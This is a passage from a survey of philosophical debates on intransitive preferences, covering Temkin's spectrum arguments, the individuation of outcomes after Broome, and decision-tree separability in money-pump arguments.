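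Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, reaches a similar practical conclusion without giving up any of the preferences. He grants that every advance would satisfy them better than staying put, but argues that advancing can sometimes fail another condition that an option must meet to be what the self-torturer ought to do.

### Trading intensity for time

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels give arguments that don't depend on differences too small to feel. Voorhoeve (2013) presents one of Temkin's cases in *Vaulting Intuition*. Someone will live for a fixed number of years in good health, apart from one painful episode. In the first version of this life, the episode is two years of excruciating torture. In the next, the torture is slightly less intense but lasts much longer, which seems worse. In each later version, the pain is a little milder and lasts much longer, and the life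 again seems worse than the one before. The last version contains one extra mosquito bite a month for a very long time, which seems far better than two years of torture. In a version from 1996, quoted in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, the mild end is a hangnail that lasts a lifetime.

The argument brings out a conflict among four claims:

- Any pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts sufficiently longer.
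- A finite series of small reductions leads from torture to a mosquito bite.
- Many years of mosquito bites are better than a long spell of torture.
- "Better than" is transitive.

Temkin concludes that one of these claims must be rejected and that transitivity is a serious candidate. Kraut, reviewing Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2012), points out that Temkin doesn't claim to have refuted transitivity, and agrees with him that the argument isn't just another sorites. The bald man's paradox relies on one hair being too little to matter, whereas the first claim above gives a positive reason for each comparison, namely that a great deal more time in pain outweighs a small gain in comfort. Anyone who rejects that claim needs a better reason than that arguments by small steps are generally unreliable.

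Voorhoeve's first objection concerns the length of a life. People can hardly imagine an episode of a million years, and a being whose psychology changed as ours does might not remain the same person for that long. If the torture begins at two years and each step doubles the duration, the episode lasts 64 years by the fifth step. Temkin suggests that seven steps might be enough, just as seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one. One year of torture would then become 128 years of mosquito bites. Voorhoeve replies that nothing supports the analogy with height. With so few steps, each reduction in pain has to be large, so it is less obvious that the longer episode is always worse.

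The other objection applies the point about similarity. Voorhoeve cites studies in which people gave too much weight to whichever feature held their attention. Neighbouring episodes are alike in intensity, so people focus on how long they last, but when comparing torture with mosquito bites they focus on intensity, so the weights shift between comparisons. Temkin asks whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597. But a series that doubles the duration each time the intensity falls by one point can't fit into a life. After 33 doublings the pain would last longer than the present age of the universe, and its intensity would still be −564. Voorhoeve claims only that the studies give reason to suspect at least one of the judgements, without saying which is wrong.

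*Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* rejects the first claim on different grounds, that not all the neighbouring episodes are comparable. It lists twelve episodes, from torture through food poisoning, flu, migraine and a sprained ankle to a mosquito bite, and describes someone choosing between them in pairs. He usually takes the shorter and more intense pain. But between flu and migraine he hesitates, keeps whichever he already has, and won't switch even for a small bonus. His refusal of the bonus suggests a preferential gap rather than indifference.

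There must be at least two such gaps. If the only one lay between flu and migraine, migraine would be better than everything milder, down to the mosquito bite. The bite would be better than torture, and torture better than everything on the way to flu. By transitivity, migraine would then be better than flu, so there would be no gap between them. A second gap blocks this inference, and the remaining preferences can be transitive. Someone who accepts this solution gives up completeness instead of transitivity. It may be hard to believe that a gap appears anywhere if the steps are very fine, but those who deny transitivity can't say exactly where it fails either.

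### Value that depends on the comparison

Temkin thinks these cases have a common explanation. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. On the Essentially Comparative View, it can also depend on which alternatives we compare it with. For example, the length of a pain might matter a great deal when we compare it with a slightly worse pain, but very little when we compare it with torture.

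Temkin offers an example from his own house. A fireplace for his den would cost $800, and a double-sided one that also warmed his study would cost $1,100. The single fireplace seemed better than none and the double one seemed worth the extra $300, but $1,100 seemed too much for something he would seldom use. Temkin thinks the options themselves may have formed a cycle. Kraut suspects that Temkin didn't know how often he would light the fire or what else the money would have bought. Kraut is more impressed by the example of three baseball teams, each of which always beats one of the others because pitching decides one pairing, batting another and strategy the third. He sees nothing in the concept of "better, all things considered" that rules out a cycle like that.

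Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that Temkin's two ideas are less closely connected than they seem, because a cycle doesn't require value to depend on outside alternatives. He invents a relation in which the taller of two objects comes first if their heights differ by at least two inches, and otherwise the heavier one does. Let A be 70 inches tall and weigh 200 pounds, B 71 inches and 180 pounds, and C 72 inches and 160 pounds. A comes before B and B before C because the first of each pair is heavier, but C comes before A because it is taller. Each comparison depends only on the features of the two objects. The self-torturer's preferences have this structure, with money deciding between close settings and pain between distant ones. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, makes the general point that transitivity can fail even if values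 never change with context, provided they have several dimensions that don't simply add up.

Conversely, an option's value can depend on the alternatives without producing a cycle. Handfield writes x >_q y for "x is better than y when the available options are q", and requires transitivity only within a single set q. Temkin's cycles combine judgements from different sets, such as A over B when only A and B are available, and B over C when only B and C are. The options in any one set may still be ordered. Voorhoeve gets a similar result by making the comparison part of the outcome. Temkin objects that a ranking then can't be carried over from one choice to the next. Handfield and Voorhoeve reply that transitivity matters more for guaranteeing that, in any choice, at least one option isn't worse than any other.

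Handfield's proposal is less helpful in the case of the self-torturer, because all 1,001 lives are available to him at the start and his preferences among them are supposed to hold then. If they do, the cycle lies within a single set of options.

Nebel (2018) tests the spectrum arguments against another principle, that anything better than a good outcome is also good. He considers series that mix good and bad experiences, and finds that the reasoning used against transitivity would also make a good outcome worse than one that isn't good. The self-torturer's case can illustrate the conflict. Suppose his life at setting 0 is good, and his life at each higher setting is better than at the one below. Then his life at 1 is good, so his life at 2 is good, and eventually so is his life in agony. Someone who accepts that every step is an improvement must either call that life good or give up the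 principle. Andreou can avoid this result because her defense of his preferences doesn't require her to claim that each step makes his life better.

### A lottery over the settings

In 2023, T. L. Williamson made an argument from risk against intransitive preferences. A simple argument of this kind uses a lottery with 1,001 equally likely tickets, numbered from 0 to 1,000. Under the first scheme, the self-torturer lives at the setting that matches his ticket number. Under the second, he lives at the setting one above his ticket number, except that ticket 1,000 gives him setting 0. Under both schemes, he receives the money that goes with his setting.

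Whichever ticket comes up, he prefers what the second scheme gives him, so it seems that he should prefer the second scheme. Yet both schemes give him each of the 1,001 lives with the same probability, 1/1,001, so it also seems that he should be indifferent. No transitive ranking of the lives produces this conflict, because the ticket that gives him the best life under the first scheme can't give him a better one under the second.

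In the von Neumann-Morgenstern framework, the two schemes are the same lottery because only the probabilities of the outcomes count. A defender of the cycle could instead use Savage's framework, where acts that assign the same lives to different tickets are different acts, and say that the self-torturer may prefer one to the other. The self-torturer would then pay to have the tickets renumbered before the draw, even though he knew this wouldn't change any of his chances. The defender could also give up the principle that one should prefer whatever turns out better on every ticket, but that principle is at least as hard to deny.

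The claim that each setting is better, not just preferred, has a parallel problem. Suppose 1,001 similar people each start at a different one of the 1,001 settings. The person at the top then moves to 0, and everyone else moves up by one. Everyone is now better off, but there is still one person at every setting, so nothing has improved if it doesn't matter who is where.

*The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2020) uses risk to defend intransitive choices. Take Gustafsson's three lotteries over cups of coffee, but let them pay dollars instead of lumps of sugar, and let the three events be equally likely. The first pays more than the second in two of the three events, the second pays more than the third in two, and the third pays more than the first in two. Someone who prefers whichever lottery is more likely to pay more therefore has cyclic preferences, even though $3 is clearly better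 than $2. This rule ignores how much more one lottery pays and, like the self-torturer's, treats lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes differently. But the example shows that intransitive choices don't have to come from intransitive value.

### Better lives and rational preferences

Asking whether one life can be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first is different from asking whether a rational person can have preferences that form such a cycle. Andreou argues that a rational person can, even if value itself has no cycles. A person with cyclic preferences might also believe that the lives have a true order, but be unable to find out where it contradicts those preferences, and not be irrational for failing to do so.

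Temkin and Rachels discuss which lives are better rather than which lives people prefer, and neither thinks that a cycle in that ranking would oblige anyone to trade their way around it. Rachels says that a rational person who accepted such a cycle would still refuse to pay for a series of trades that led back to the start, because paying would be pointless. He denies that rational people must always act on what is better. Temkin adds that people also have an overarching aim that their lives go well, and going broke would defeat that aim.

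*Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* argues that this is inadequate even when no payments are involved. Suppose someone can choose any of the twelve painful episodes. If the episodes form a cycle, each is worse than some other, so a rule against choosing anything worse than an alternative excludes them all. A person who concluded that every choice was equally good might pick at random and get excruciating torture, without having traded anything or lost any money. Anyone who believes in cycles of value therefore needs a rule that explains why this is a mistake. The rule about covered options might do so if it were restated in terms of "better than" instead of preference.

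Kraut is less worried. He thinks that when the best standard of comparison gives no order, people can fall back on a second-best standard that does, as a buyer of one of the three baseball teams might choose by runs scored. If no such standard were available, they would have to accept that they had passed up something better.

Unlike trading contracts, choosing a life may happen only once. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, describes a student, Sophie, who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics, and must choose one subject for her degree. Nobody can use her as a money pump, because she makes only one choice. But she can't justify any choice to herself. She could ignore one option and follow her preference between the other two, but she would be leaving out something she thinks relevant. She may resolve the problem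 by seeing the options differently, for example by noticing that philosophy would let her study quantum theory, or by settling for a weaker justification. If neither works, Sandmann counts her as undecided. That may be compatible with calling her irrational, but it describes the problem from her own point of view and doesn't depend on anyone exploiting her through trades.

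## Which differences between outcomes may rationally count

Levy used John Broome's example of Maurice against the money-pump argument. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, home to Rome because cities bore him, and mountaineering to home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering just to stay at home.

Maurice can remove the cycle by counting "home" as two outcomes. From best to worst, he then ranks:

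1. home when the alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home when the alternative is mountaineering

This ranking is transitive and fits all three of his choices. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a similar example from Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but takes a small apple over a big one out of politeness. Filipović (2024) points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that such cycles can arise whenever something matters in some comparisons but not in others.

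### The emptiness problem

If people may split outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out nothing. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. This looks irrational, but Herb can use Maurice's defence and treat buying Fiat as a different outcome when the alternative is different. He then has a transitive ranking, with "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" first, Renault second, Volkswagen third, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" last.

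The same move works for any cycle. Suppose Herb includes the alternative in the description of every outcome. His three shares become six outcomes, such as "Renault when the alternative is Fiat". Each of his three choices compares two of the six, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons have an outcome in common, so his choices can't violate it. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. The redescription resembles Shah's construction, which fits a utility function to any behaviour, but it only has to mention the rejected option.

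### Requirements of indifference

Broome's remedy is to limit which differences between outcomes count, and he states the limit in two ways. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. The second allows outcomes to be described in any way but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier.

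In the second version, transitivity again constrains Herb's preferences. Suppose he must be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes. He prefers one of them to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the other Fiat outcome. By transitivity, he strictly prefers the first Fiat outcome to the second. The indifference requirement forbids this, so he must give up one of his three original preferences.

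Whether Maurice must do the same depends on whether cowardice is a justifier. According to Filipović, Broome would let Maurice distinguish the two ways of staying at home if refusing to go mountaineering really is cowardly, because the cowardice would make staying at home worse. Mamou takes Broome's principle to imply that the two are the same outcome, which would bring back the cycle. Applying the principle here requires a judgement about what is cowardly and whether it matters.

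Moderate Humeans think that preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent with each other, never in themselves. David Hume's example, which Mamou quotes, is that someone who would sacrifice the whole world to avoid a scratched finger isn't going against reason. Broome concludes, in a passage that Mamou also quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". He argues that without requirements of indifference, consistency places no limit on what people choose, so moderate Humeans end up agreeing with extreme Humeans, who allow any pattern of preferences. But a requirement of indifference makes some preferences irrational in themselves, which no Humean can accept.

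### The contract that the academic could have kept

Gustafsson adopts a similar principle to defend the money-pump argument. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

Gustafsson's principle differs from Broome's when rationality requires a preferential gap. If two outcomes are so unlike that nobody could reasonably compare them, no preference between them would be rational, so Broome's principle would count them as one outcome. Gustafsson's principle would count them as two, because a preferential gap isn't indifference.

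His principle seems to lead to a contradiction in the case of the coffee drinker who doesn't worry about sugar. If the drinker must be indifferent between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, yet one differs from three. This is impossible, because identity is transitive. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell the first two cups apart indirectly, because the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three, while the cup with two doesn't.

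The academic in the dean's office prefers A−, the original contract with $20 less, to B, but could escape the Upfront Money Pump by preferring B to "A− when I could have kept A". Under Gustafsson's principle, A− and "A− when I could have kept A" are different outcomes if rationality permits a preference between them, and the academic may then refuse the deal. If rationality requires indifference, they are the same outcome, and the academic can't rank one above B and the other below it.

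Gustafsson argues separately, in his case against resolute choice, that rationality requires indifference here. The principle alone doesn't show that the academic should ignore the forgone contract.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Maurice's ranking puts "home when the alternative is Rome" above mountaineering, but nobody could offer him that choice. If he could go mountaineering instead of staying at home, the alternative to home would be mountaineering rather than Rome. Gustafsson calls a preference practical if someone could choose between the two things it compares, and non-practical otherwise. Broome and James Dreier had already drawn this distinction in the 1990s.

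Dreier uses non-practical preferences to answer the emptiness problem. Maurice prefers "home when the alternative is Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering, even though he will never face that choice. To find out whether he does, Dreier would ask him to imagine staying at home without being a coward. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are cyclic after all.

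Mamou objects that people whose preferences make sense can fail this test. In his example, Mauricette prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Unlike Maurice, she doesn't prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. Dreier could reply that for her the question is whether she prefers "Rome when the alternative is mountaineering" to home. Mamou accepts that Dreier could extend the test this way, but thinks people would then have to check too many imaginary comparisons.

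A more serious objection, from Filipović, is that Herb can pass the test by saying he also prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, which makes his ranking transitive but no more sensible.

Non-practical preferences, which no offer could test, raise a different problem for Gustafsson because a dealer can't exploit them. Suppose Maurice prefers mountaineering even to "home when the alternative is Rome". His preferences are then cyclic, but nobody can money-pump him. Gustafsson answers that Maurice may rationally care about cowardice, but not about the alternative as such. On this view, Maurice must be indifferent between "home when the alternative is Rome" and "home without being a coward", so they are the same outcome.

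Maurice could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, for instance if a doctor's warning gave him a respectable excuse to stay at home. If he would still rather go mountaineering, he has a practical cycle that the dealer can exploit, but if he would rather stay at home, he has no cycle. The same answer applies to Herb, provided that nothing like cowardice distinguishes his two Fiat outcomes.

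In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, Sobel (1997) distinguishes two meanings of "preference". Pairwise preferences are hypothetical choices, and they can form a cycle even when rational. Preferences proper compare the values a person actually places on things, and Sobel argues that these preferences can't form a cycle.

Maurice's case shows how both claims could be true. Suppose his four outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to him. Jeffrey's decision theory, which Mamou applies to this case, also gives a value to "staying at home" when the alternative is unspecified. This value is an average of 4 and 1, weighted by how likely staying at home is to be cowardly. If that probability is one half, staying at home is worth 2.5, less than Rome but more than mountaineering. Learning that Rome is the only alternative raises the value to 4, and learning that mountaineering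 is the only alternative lowers it to 1. His choices from the three pairs form a cycle, but at any moment he places only one value on each option.

Gustafsson's practical preferences are attitudes that a choice could reveal, whereas Sobel's pairwise preferences are themselves hypothetical choices. Sobel's distinction explains how Maurice can be rational. But Herb's values could also change with each offer, so showing what is wrong with him still requires a judgement about which changes are reasonable.

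### Who decides what counts

Filipović doubts that anyone can distinguish cowardice from Herb's dislikes without begging the question. He imagines a second Maurice, who would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly watching it after refusing to go mountaineering. If this feeling is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat isn't. We seem to need to know whether Maurice may reasonably care about feeling silly before we can decide whether it makes staying at home a worse outcome.

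If people decide for themselves which differences count, nearly every cycle disappears. Someone who ranks an outcome high in one comparison and low in another usually has a reason, and can use it to split the outcome in two. If other people decide, they need a theory of which concerns are reasonable. That theory can't consist only of rules of consistency, and what counts as reasonable will vary with the circumstances. For example, refusing to go mountaineering may be cowardly in one society and not in another. Two people with the same preferences and reasons could then differ in whether they are rational. Maurice might also ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

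Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find an ambiguity in Broome's word "rational". A choice is rational in a thin sense if it fits the agent's own desires and beliefs, and in a thick sense only if those desires and beliefs are also justified. A polite guest's choices are easily rational in the thin sense, but whether they are rational in the thick sense depends on whether politeness is appropriate at that table. Broome needs the thick sense if his principle is to exclude desires like Herb's.

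Dreier noticed a different problem with the thin sense. An observer can often invent a desire that would make someone's choices consistent, but that desire may not be the person's actual reason. Baccelli and Mongin would therefore rather rely on the agent's actual preferences, though these may be hard to discover. One can ask a guest about politeness, but people asked whether they distinguish two ways of winning nothing in a lottery may not understand the question.

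Mamou defends the moderate Humean by separating decision theory from a theory of representation. He argues that decision theory always assumes that the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the agent. For example, a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball assumes that the gambler cares only about the money. If the gambler also cares about the colour for its own sake, the outcomes should include it. Similarly, Maurice may describe his problem with one way of staying at home or with two, but he can't claim that both descriptions capture exactly what he cares about. His preferences are irrational if the first description does, but may be rational if the second does. On Mamou's view, the theory of representation should choose between the descriptions, so Broome expects decision theory to answer a question outside its scope.

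The division helps to locate mistakes. In a well-known experiment, people choose between programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives. They usually prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600, but prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will. The two choices are inconsistent if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome. Anyone who thinks the subjects made a mistake must therefore defend that claim about the descriptions as well as a claim about preferences.

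But Herb can also say that his description contains everything he cares about. The theory of representation could exclude that description only by implying that he cares about the wrong things. Mamou concedes that he hasn't ruled out an argument against Humeans at that stage. He may have answered Broome's charge against decision theory, but whether Herb's values can be wrong remains an open question.

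### Three paradoxes redescribed

Baccelli and Mongin think that principles of individuation don't address the main problem with redescription. They argue that redescriptions are often incomplete and unconnected to the rest of decision theory, and that they tend to save an axiom only by ensuring that it never applies. In their view, a good redescription should let us derive the puzzling choices from the axiom. They test the strategy on three cases.

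The first, from Sen, concerns someone who politely avoids taking the largest piece of cake. They take the medium piece when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small piece when the large one is not on offer. This breaks the rule that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. Choices that maximise a single preference relation, transitive or not, always obey this rule, so it is more basic than transitivity.

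One can redescribe the medium piece as "the second largest" in the first set and "the largest" in the second. The smaller set is then no longer part of the larger one, so the rule holds only because it doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin find the same weakness in a formal theory of choice under social norms, although that theory does connect the example with the rest of decision theory.

The second case is Maurice Allais's paradox. Someone draws one of 100 numbered balls and receives a prize in millions of francs:

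| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| G2 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| G3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| G4 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to prefer G1 to G2 and G4 to G3. But G1 and G2 pay the same as each other on balls 12–100, and so do G3 and G4. On balls 1–11, G1 pays the same as G3, and G2 pays the same as G4. Savage's Sure Thing Principle therefore requires anyone who prefers G1 to G2 to prefer G3 to G4.

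On the usual redescription, winning nothing with G2 brings regret because G1 was certain to pay, while winning nothing with G4 brings much less. Baccelli and Mongin reply that someone who chose G1 would also regret missing 500 if one of the first ten balls came up. A full theory of regret has to include this too. If it compares the gambles ball by ball, the regrets are the same in both choices, so it can't explain why the preference changes.

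Regret can save the Sure Thing Principle, but it doesn't explain the preferences. Disappointment can explain them, because it depends on how far a prize falls short of the gamble's average. Winning nothing is 139 below the average for G2 but only 50 below the average for G4. However, the value of drawing ball 11 then depends on what the other balls would have paid, which violates the Sure Thing Principle.

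In the third case, Daniel Ellsberg's, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite.

In Ellsberg's case, the most successful redescription also changes the states of the world. It separates uncertainty about the contents of the urn from uncertainty about which ball will be drawn. Ellsberg's preferences can follow from some existing theories that apply expected utility to each kind of uncertainty but not to the two together. Baccelli and Mongin count this as close to a success, though it requires a modest change to the theory it was meant to protect.

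Maurice's first defence has the same weakness as the redescription of Sen's cake. If the description of every outcome includes its alternative, transitivity never applies to his choices. It is better to describe the outcomes by whether they involve cowardice, because transitivity then implies that Maurice prefers staying at home to mountaineering whenever staying at home wouldn't be cowardly. We could test this by seeing what he prefers after a doctor warns him against mountaineering.

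### Two ways to avoid the line

One way to avoid deciding which differences count is to allow them all. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists often define utility over material goods, because they want to predict what people will buy. Philosophers usually define it over everything an agent ultimately cares about, so they have no reason to describe outcomes in terms of money or goods by default. On this definition, any behaviour fits expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks it should, since someone's only goal could be to behave in exactly that way.

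Schwarz therefore rejects the restrictions that Broome and Gustafsson propose. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and pays to get it. This person is doing what they ought to do, given what they want. Schwarz would call the desire irrational, but would not say that the choice violates expected utility theory.

Schwarz's view separates criticism of a person's desires from criticism of the choices they make given those desires, while a requirement of indifference runs the two together. Herb may be foolish to care which shares he turned down, but if he does care, his choices serve his desires. This view makes the money-pump argument depend much more on judgments about which desires are rational. An academic who minds having given up A could refuse the dean's deal without violating any axiom, so a critic would have to show that the desire itself is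 irrational.

Filipović would instead describe outcomes in terms of things that people can choose or exchange whatever else is on offer, such as staying at home. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, but Filipović accepts that they may still be rational and concludes that transitivity isn't a universal requirement. Which rule of choice is rational may depend on the situation, as in Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of ecological rationality, in which a rule's rationality depends on how well it performs in a given environment. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one offered and avoid switching endlessly between them. Filipović admits that this is only a sketch and that it remains to be worked out which rules suit which situations.

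One of his arguments is that transitivity among finely described outcomes doesn't prevent exploitation. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip. He pays to swap it for Rome, then pays again to stay at home. When the dealer offers him mountaineering once more, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays to go. He ends up with his original trip and less money, although his ranking of the four outcomes is transitive. Broome replies that the dealer has changed what Maurice holds, as if the dealer had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović finds this unconvincing, because the dealer uses no information that Maurice lacks.

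But Maurice can avoid the loss if he plans ahead. He can foresee that if he gives up Rome for home, he will end up paying to go mountaineering. He prefers Rome, so he stops there after one payment. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on him either. Suppose the dealer offers to leave him with the mountaineering trip for a fee and, if he declines, will offer him home in exchange for it, and finally Rome. Maurice would refuse home, since giving up mountaineering for it would be cowardly, and accept Rome. Because he prefers Rome to mountaineering, he has no reason to pay the fee. So when outcomes are finely described, Maurice can be exploited only if he treats each offer as if it were the last.

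### Whether a bare date can justify a preference

The same principles can be applied to time. It would be too strong to require indifference between the same cup of coffee on Monday and on Tuesday. The coffee drinker with a long meeting on Monday had good reason to want more sugar that day than on Tuesday. If the day could make no difference, the drinker would have to:

- prefer three lumps on Monday to one on Monday
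- be indifferent between one on Monday and one on Tuesday
- prefer one on Tuesday to three on Tuesday
- be indifferent between three on Tuesday and three on Monday

These attitudes violate transitivity, so a sensible preference would count as irrational. A plausible requirement can cover only a difference in date, with the meeting and everything else the drinker cares about held fixed.

Gustafsson's treatment of Maurice suggests an argument for such a requirement. If Maurice may rationally care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such, perhaps the drinker may rationally care about the meeting but not about the day being Monday. Moving the meeting to Tuesday would show which the drinker cares about. Someone who wanted extra sugar on Mondays for no further reason would resemble Herb.

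The emptiness problem also has a temporal version. Every trade takes time, so if a difference in date alone makes two outcomes different, nobody ever trades their way back to the same outcome. The academic could then say that the full professorship at noon is worth $60 more than the full professorship at eleven.

However, many people want good things sooner, and not only because a delayed reward may never arrive. A Humean won't call this impatience irrational, because that would mean criticising a preference taken by itself. Gustafsson's principle merges two outcomes only if rationality requires indifference between them, so outcomes that differ only in date stay distinct unless rationality requires indifference to the date. On Schwarz's view, impatience belongs in the utility function whether or not it is reasonable.

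Allowing bare dates to count wouldn't make transitivity empty, either. The tickets for next Monday's shirt all concern the same Monday, so dates don't remove a cycle among them. Dates can remove a cycle only when the outcomes occur at different times. Even then, the bare date may not be the reason for the preference. An academic who pays $20 to settle at once may want to avoid an hour of haggling, which is a much better reason than the mere difference between eleven o'clock and noon.

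### Whether order can

Order is harder to separate from other differences. Three cups of coffee that get sweeter may offer a different experience from the same cups in reverse, and the notes of a tune played backwards make a different tune. If rationality always required people to ignore order, a traveller who enjoys changing cities would count as irrational. The trips A-A-B-B and A-B-A-B include each city equally often, but the first has one change and the second has three.

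Order also differs from the features Herb relies on because it is part of what happens, not just of what might have happened. Even Filipović, who opposes splitting outcomes by their alternatives, allows an outcome to include its history. In an example he takes from Dreier, $100 that someone stole is a different outcome from $100 that they were given. By the same reasoning, the trip A-B-C-A can be a different outcome from staying in A, but having had the option to stay in A does not make the trip a different outcome.

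The case for requiring indifference is strongest when order affects nothing else. Suppose someone needs two identical injections, one in each arm, and will pay $20 to have the left arm done first. If the order makes no difference to the pain, the risk or anything else they can name, the preference looks as arbitrary as Herb's. But someone who lights candles in a fixed order may say that the order is the point of the ceremony. We can treat these two people differently only if we judge that a ceremony can give order a value it lacks at the doctor's, and that judgement doesn't follow from the transitivity axiom.

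## Whether past choices may affect what is rational now

When the dean offers to sell back the full professorship, the academic has already held it and given it up. Someone who took this into account could refuse to pay and remain an associate professor. The money-pump argument rules this out by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. At the last offer, the academic can reach only B, the associate professorship, and A−, the full professorship with $20 less. They prefer A−, so they pay.

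Making a plan doesn't help if it has no effect on later choices. Suppose the academic first considers every possible outcome of the trades: A, A−, B and C. The rule against covered options excludes A− because A is among them. The academic settles on B and makes the first two trades to get it. But by the third offer A is no longer available, so the rule no longer excludes A−, and they trade B for A− because they prefer it. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, and it leaves the academic as badly off as treating each offer as if it were the only one. If they had continued to count A among the options, the rule would still have excluded A− and they would have stopped at B.

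A money pump can work even on an agent who remembers past choices. The academic may remember every trade and use those memories as evidence, for instance about how the dean bargains. The past may also change the outcomes themselves, as when a third cup of coffee is less welcome than a first. Separability implies only that once we fix what the agent can still reach and what they expect, the past gives them no further reason to choose one option over another.

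Memory alone also wouldn't stop the Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean asks for the $20 at the start, when the academic has no trades to remember. To keep A for free, the academic must later turn down C, which they prefer to A, and be able to count on doing so. They might turn C down either because the past is part of what they value or because they are sticking to a plan they adopted earlier.

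### The mother's coin

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) contains the best-known example of a past event that seems to matter. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. The coin lands heads, so Abigail wins.

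Suppose Benjamin now asks for another toss. He argues that his mother can either give the treat to Abigail or toss a coin, and that she preferred to toss when she had those options a minute ago. She refuses. Whether her choices are consistent depends on what counts as an outcome, as the table shows with illustrative values.

| Option | Value if only who gets the treat counts | Value if how she decided counts too |
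|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: give it to Abigail | 1 | 0 |
| Before the toss: toss the coin | 1 | 1 |
| After heads: give it to Abigail | 1 | 1 |
| After heads: toss again | 1 | ½ |

In the middle column, the treat is worth 1 whoever gets it. A toss is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as handing the treat over, so under expected utility theory she has no reason to toss. If she prefers to toss anyway, separability implies that she should still prefer it after heads, since the same outcomes are available. She would keep tossing, and neither child would ever get the treat.

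In the last column, the treat is worth 1 if it goes to the winner of a fair toss and 0 otherwise, so tossing a coin is better than simply handing the treat to one child. After heads, Abigail has won. A second toss would give Benjamin an even chance of the treat, but only because his mother had ignored the toss he lost. Even if his mother thought a second toss fair, it would be worth 1, no more than giving the treat to Abigail, so she has no reason to toss again. Her choices are consistent, and they depend only on outcomes she can still reach, because those outcomes now include the first toss.

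According to Gustafsson, if the mother may rationally care about fairness, Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes, so the mother's choices are no evidence against separability. Peter Hammond's version of the principle also allows outcomes to be distinguished this way. According to a summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret, sunk costs and the decision process, belongs in the consequences. Peter Wakker, in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, attributes apparent cases of this kind to confounding factors, such as a commitment from outside the problem or a choice point that the description omits. A mother who has told her children that the coin will decide has made such a commitment.

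### Risks that someone has already run

Machina drew a different lesson while defending people whose preferences among gambles violate expected utility theory. Some of them choose as Allais thought reasonable, taking the certain 100 million francs in the first problem and the riskier gamble in the second.

Suppose that before they choose, they will learn whether the ball's number is between 12 and 100. If it is, they get 100 in the first problem and nothing in the second. If it isn't, they choose in both problems between 100 for certain and ten chances in eleven of 500. Their preferences imply planning to take the 100 in the first problem and the gamble in the second. But once they know that the ball is one of the first eleven, the two problems offer the same options. Separability then requires the same choice in both, so they will abandon their plan in one of them.

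Machina replied that a risk someone has run doesn't become irrelevant when it fails to materialise. The person in the first problem has just missed a very likely 100, and the person in the second has just escaped a very likely nothing, so the two may reasonably choose differently now. He also thought the argument against them begs the question. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes him as saying that it assumes "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject".

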